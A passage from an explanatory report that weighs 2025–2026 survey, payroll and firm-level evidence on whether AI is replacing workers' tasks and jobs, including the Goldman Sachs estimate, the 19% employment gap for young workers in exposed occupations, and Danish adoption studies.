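The Groundwork survey's question about replacement concerns whole jobs and the future. Among employed people, 6% expected AI to replace their job, while 34% thought that unlikely and expected AI to improve their job by helping with some tasks. Ipsos offered no answer option for people who expected to keep their job but lose some of their tasks, which is the change the March survey measured.

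Gallup has asked about the effects of AI on work more directly than the others. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organizations that had introduced AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done in their organization. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. They may spend less time writing because AI now writes some of their texts, or just because they write them faster.

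Only Epoch AI asked workers whether AI had taken over work that people used to do. The other surveys can therefore show that enough people use AI at work for the March result to be plausible, but they can't confirm it.

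## 2025 to 2026: what employment evidence says about restructuring

Employment records can show, at least in principle, whether handing tasks to AI has changed how many jobs there are, who gets them or what they pay, which surveys of AI use can't. Through mid-2026 these records show no broad loss of jobs in the United States. However, young people in the occupations most exposed to AI have fallen behind in employment, mainly because employers hire fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

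### What restructuring would look like

A labor market can change a great deal without a fall in total employment. If employers cut a million clerical jobs and added a million nursing jobs, many people would have to change occupations. Some researchers therefore rank occupations by AI exposure and check whether employment, hiring, pay or unemployment has changed differently in the more exposed ones since ChatGPT came out. Others compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not.

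Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. A review by the think tank Brookings notes that exposed occupations may also differ in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can do the work from home, and how much employers rely on immigrants. Measures of exposure also differ on which occupations rank highest. Firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster or slower than others.

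The most direct measure of restructuring is the occupational mix, or the share of workers in each occupation. According to Brookings, the mix has recently changed about as fast as it did after 1984 and 1996, when computers and then the internet came into commercial use. Brookings also found that the pace did not pick up after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against unusually fast restructuring, but computers and the internet eventually transformed many occupations. The measure also misses changes within an occupation, for example if accounting firms hire experienced accountants instead of graduates but employ the same number of accountants overall.

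Early studies found little effect on workers in general. The Economic Innovation Group (2025), a think tank, used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to calculate the chance that workers at each level of exposure to AI would be out of the labor force a year later. That chance was lowest for the most exposed workers and had been roughly flat since 2022. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found some link between exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers. They inferred that AI had affected total unemployment only slightly.

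### Goldman Sachs' 16,000 jobs a month

Alongside the Epoch AI survey, NBC cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of about 16,000 US jobs lost to AI each month. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) describes this more carefully as a reduction in monthly payroll growth over the past year. If AI reduced a month's payroll growth from 80,000 jobs to 64,000, for example, there would be 16,000 fewer jobs than without AI, but nobody would necessarily have lost a job.

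The bank's economists estimated the number of these jobs rather than counting them. They scored each occupation on how easily AI could displace its workers, and combined this with an index of how far the work still needs human judgment or physical presence. Insurance claims clerks and bill collectors rank high on substitution, and judges and construction managers rank high on augmentation. The economists then used a regression to estimate how employment had changed with each score. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* that substitution removed about 25,000 jobs a month and augmentation added about 9,000.

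Goldman Sachs also estimates that AI raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. This is roughly the same result as the 16,000 jobs a month, which come to 192,000 a year, or about 0.1% of the US labor force. The effect is small compared with the task replacement found in the March survey. The 25,000 jobs a month removed by substitution add up to 300,000 a year, or about one lost job for every 57 of the estimated 17 million workers who had handed part of their job to AI.

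The true effect on total employment was probably even smaller because, as Goldman Sachs acknowledges, its estimate doesn't fully include hiring for data center construction or the extra demand that arises when AI makes people richer and products cheaper. By the end of May the bank had lowered its figure to about 11,000. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the change to data center construction, which was adding roughly 9,000 jobs a month. These jobs are separate from the 9,000 that the April estimate attributed to augmentation. The lower figure doesn't mean that AI was replacing fewer office workers, and those workers can't easily become electricians.

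Goldman Sachs separately tracks layoffs that companies attribute to AI. It counted about 21,900 in April 2026 and 136,000 over three years. US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month. Company announcements are poor evidence because they can overstate or understate AI's effect. Brookings notes that a chief executive would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit to having over-hired, while a company that leaves positions unfilled announces nothing.

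### Total employment in the Current Population Survey

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, also used the CPS and found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in aggregate employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). A follow-up study that accounted for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations reached a similar result.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, the increase should be clearly larger in the most exposed occupations. The similar increases suggest that the labor market has weakened for everyone.

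The CPS measures the whole workforce well, but Brookings points out that its sample limits any analysis of narrow age groups by level of exposure. If the sample includes 1,000 people from such a group in a given month, an unemployment rate of 6% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so a rise from 5% to 6% could easily be chance. Combining several months gives researchers a larger sample but makes it harder to tell when a change began. A finding of no effect in the CPS is therefore good evidence about workers in general but much weaker evidence about, for example, 23-year-old programmers.

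### Fear of job loss and measured job loss

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) compares what workers expect with what has happened. It uses six survey waves from December 2024 to March 2026, covering about 25,100 people. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who used generative AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

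This 20% is an average probability, not a share of workers like the one in five from the Epoch AI survey. Most people were less worried than the average suggests, because a minority with high estimates raises it. Among those who did not use AI at work, 53% put the risk below 5%. The result is therefore compatible with the Groundwork survey, in which only 6% of employed people expected AI to replace their job.

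Workers who used AI more were more fearful. Among workers in similar occupations and demographic groups, using AI for ten more hours a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming or technology design, while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people learn how replaceable they are by watching AI do the core of their job. If so, which tasks AI takes over matters more to workers than whether it takes over any.

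To measure actual effects, Hartley and colleagues compared occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, using this equation:

outcome = αₒ + δₜ + β × (exposureₒ × afterₜ) + error

The outcome is, for example, the number of job postings in occupation o in month t. The term αₒ absorbs lasting differences between occupations, and δₜ absorbs anything that affects all of them in the same month, such as a recession. The variable "after" is 0 until November 2022 and 1 from then on. The coefficient β measures how much more the outcome changed in the more exposed occupations. It captures the effect of AI only if all occupations would have followed parallel paths without AI. If AI affected every occupation equally, δₜ would absorb the effect and β would be zero.

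Hartley and colleagues convert exposure to AI into a predicted rate of AI use. For every ten-percentage-point increase in predicted use, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the share of workers who moved from a job into unemployment each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither result differs significantly from zero. They conclude that the data rule out anything close to the displacement people fear.

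The data rule out only a rise of more than about 0.37 percentage points in the monthly rate of moves into unemployment. Because that rate is around 1.1%, it could have risen by a third without contradicting the data. The analysis also groups workers of all ages together. When Hartley and colleagues replaced their exposure measure with one based largely on how people use Claude, they found a statistically significant 11% fall in job postings. They distrust this result because pressure to save on labor could lead firms both to use AI and to post fewer jobs.

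Timing is a bigger problem for the comparison with workers' fears. Before March 2026, Hartley and colleagues asked only people who used AI at work about job loss, so the average for all workers depends on the March wave. Those respondents were predicting events up to March 2028. The postings data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in November 2025, before they answered. The fears had not come true by then, but the data can't show whether they were wrong, and Hartley and colleagues leave that question open.

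### The 19% gap for young workers

The strongest evidence of restructuring comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, enough to study young workers in exposed occupations separately.

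Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which may be a mild slowdown. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The much-quoted 19% combines these two figures. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

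So the 19% gap does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. The gap also overstates the number of missing jobs if young people moved into less exposed occupations, because each move makes one group smaller and the other larger. For example, if each group starts with 100 young workers and ten switch from exposed to less exposed occupations, the groups number 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although everyone still has a job. In the ADP sample, however, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did fall, by about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew.

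The gap has also widened, from 15% in data through July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence linking the gap to task replacement. They used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations, which separates requests for AI to do a task from requests for help with it. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude to do tasks, and was flat or rising where people used it more as an aid. This pattern would be hard to explain if AI were irrelevant. But the conversations are a rough guide to what happens in an occupation, since they cover one company's product and don't reliably identify the user's job.

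Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they list several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education level. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample contains few firms with under ten employees, and following the same firms over time leaves out start-ups, where some of the new jobs may be.

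Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began to raise them in March 2022, and research cited by SIEPR finds that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after that but before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it persists when they control for how sensitive occupations are to rates. SIEPR suggests that other causes may have started the fall in young workers' employment and that AI may have contributed later, when more people used it and it could do more. In an earlier version of the paper with additional controls, the fall was not notable until 2024.

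Studies disagree about whether AI has affected pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in the number of workers but not in base pay, which excludes bonuses. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found the opposite: a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 where AI use was high, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was steepest for low-paid and service workers and absent for top earners. Their measure of exposure is based on the use of Claude, so Hartley and colleagues' objection to such measures applies here too. The two studies also cover different periods and use different kinds of data, and until someone explains the disagreement, neither result is a firm basis for a claim about wages.

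### New graduates, job seekers and Danish firms

Studies published in the fall of 2026 looked more closely at people entering work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors and finds that for new graduates in those most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Moving to less exposed work can therefore mean lower pay even for those who find a job.

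Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such deterioration in CPS data for June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result.

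The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Fairlie and Wu's main result covers recent graduates in all fields, so a nursing graduate counts as much as a computer science graduate. Graduates who take lower-paid work in a shop earn less but are not unemployed. The CPS also includes few recent graduates in any one month, so a modest rise in their unemployment could have gone undetected.

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland examined how people enter and leave unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially for young workers. In SIEPR's comparison, the least exposed fifth did slightly worse. The results probably differ because the two studies measure exposure differently or because SIEPR compares only the most and least exposed groups. Kaymak also found that workers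 in exposed occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing or leaving their jobs any faster than before.

Evidence from Denmark shows a similar pattern inside firms. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used monthly wage records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023. They compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend, because firms that adopt AI tend to be larger to begin with. Relative to non-adopters, employment at these firms was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The firms had hired fewer people rather than laying off more, and the shortfall was 25% in exposed occupations and 7% in others. Wages did not change.

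The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. These firms employ too few people to affect total employment in Denmark. Exposed Danish industries lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to AI adoption.

Other studies of firms point the other way. SIEPR cites US research in which firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. Successful firms can more easily afford new software, so growth may have led to adoption, not the reverse. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites another Danish study, which found the same gap between young and older workers as in the United States. But the study found no relation between changes at a firm and whether it encouraged employees to use AI. If AI were the main cause, the gap should be wider at firms that promote its use, unless employees elsewhere use it just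 as much on their own.

### What workers report about whole jobs

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, surveyed workers about whole jobs rather than the parts of jobs that the Epoch AI survey covered. YouGov interviewed 1,250 employed adults for him between 30 July and 4 August 2026. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% had received a promotion or advancement they believed was related to it. An estimated 11% of workers had given tasks to AI by March, more than three times the share who reported losing a job to it.

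As Dixon acknowledges, none of the respondents was jobless, so the 3% includes only people who lost a job and then found another. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 workers lose their jobs to AI, and 30 of them are working again at the time of the survey. Of the 980 people then employed, 30 report a loss, which is about 3%, although the true share is 5%. The longer people stay out of work, the larger the undercount, and Kaymak's results suggest that time out of work has grown most in the occupations where AI is most likely to be the cause.

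This undercount is limited. Unemployment was 4.1% in July, so even if every unemployed person had lost their job to AI, the share would rise by only about 4 points, and most of them were out of work for other reasons. People who gave up looking, retired early or went back to school would add to the total, though EIG found no increase in such exits among exposed workers up to 2025. The survey also misses graduates whom no employer hired, because they had no job to lose. This omission is more serious because most of the evidence for an effect of AI concerns hiring.

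The 3% could also be too high. It represents roughly 5 million US workers. Goldman Sachs estimates that substitution removed 25,000 jobs a month over the past year. Even if it had done so since January 2023, the total would be only about 1.1 million. Workers often don't know why they lost a job, and some may blame AI because their employer did. Only about 38 people in the sample said yes, so a dozen mistaken answers would make a large difference.

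The 6% and the 3% also don't show that AI created twice as many jobs as it destroyed, because a survey of employed people covers nearly everyone who gained a job but only some of those who lost one. Someone who left a secure position to become an AI compliance specialist is part of the 6%, even though the number of people in work has not changed.

### How tasks can disappear while employment holds

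Millions of workers can hand tasks to AI while total employment stays flat or grows. In the task model, cheaper production and new tasks offset some of the lost work. If AI reduces the labor a design studio needs for each design by a tenth, the studio needs a tenth fewer designers for the same number of orders. But if it lowers its prices and receives 11% more orders, it needs as many designers as before, and it would have to hire if orders rose further.

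The offset may not benefit the workers who lost the tasks. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates the effect of a firm's AI adoption into a firm-wide productivity gain and changes in the tasks of each type of worker. A growing studio may need more salespeople and fewer junior designers, and its total headcount wouldn't show either change.

Workers may also fill the saved time with other work. SIEPR describes a large Danish study in which AI adoption changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. This is the closest available parallel to the March survey because it shows that tasks changed without changes in jobs among the same workers.

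Even an employer that needs fewer people can often avoid layoffs by not replacing everyone who leaves. For example, a company with 100 employees might lose 15 each year to other jobs or retirement. If AI allows 95 people to do the work, the company can hire ten replacements instead of 15. It shrinks by 5% without dismissing anyone, but its hiring falls by a third. Young people bear most of this reduction because employees of all ages leave, while many new hires are just starting out. This would explain why several studies find fewer hires and longer job searches but no increase in layoffs. Stable layoff figures are therefore only weak evidence that AI has no effect on employment.

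A large fall in employment among a small group has little effect on total employment. If we assume that roughly 4% of all employees are aged 22 to 25 and work in exposed occupations, an 11% fall in their number reduces total employment by about 0.4%. Employment in the ADP sample grew by 6% over the same three and a half years, so nobody looking only at the total would notice the decline. The loss to the economy is even smaller if some of these young people find other work.

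### Which findings support which reading

The hiring studies are the best support for Miailhe's claim of restructuring in real time. If AI is the cause, employers are changing whom they hire, and the widening of the gap from 15% to 19% provides evidence about pace that the March survey lacks. However, this restructuring affects a narrow group, not one in five workers or even one in nine. Miailhe also inferred restructuring from replaced tasks, and no US study has yet followed workers who gave tasks to AI to see what happened to their jobs or to the people their employers would otherwise have hired.

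The best evidence that AI changes jobs without eliminating them is that employment has grown even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and layoffs there have not clearly risen. This makes the view fairly convincing about people who already have a job, but less convincing about young people looking for one. In November 2026, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* presented the view mainly as an expectation that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

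Workers' fears, which concern the future, and the reasons companies give for layoffs don't offer much support to either side. The 3% in Dixon's survey could be too low or too high. Both sides could cite Goldman Sachs, since substitution outweighed augmentation by nearly three to one while unemployment rose by only a tenth of a point. But the bank's economists decided in advance which occupations AI would replace and which it would help, so anything else that hurt clerks more than construction managers in the past year would also be counted as an effect of AI.
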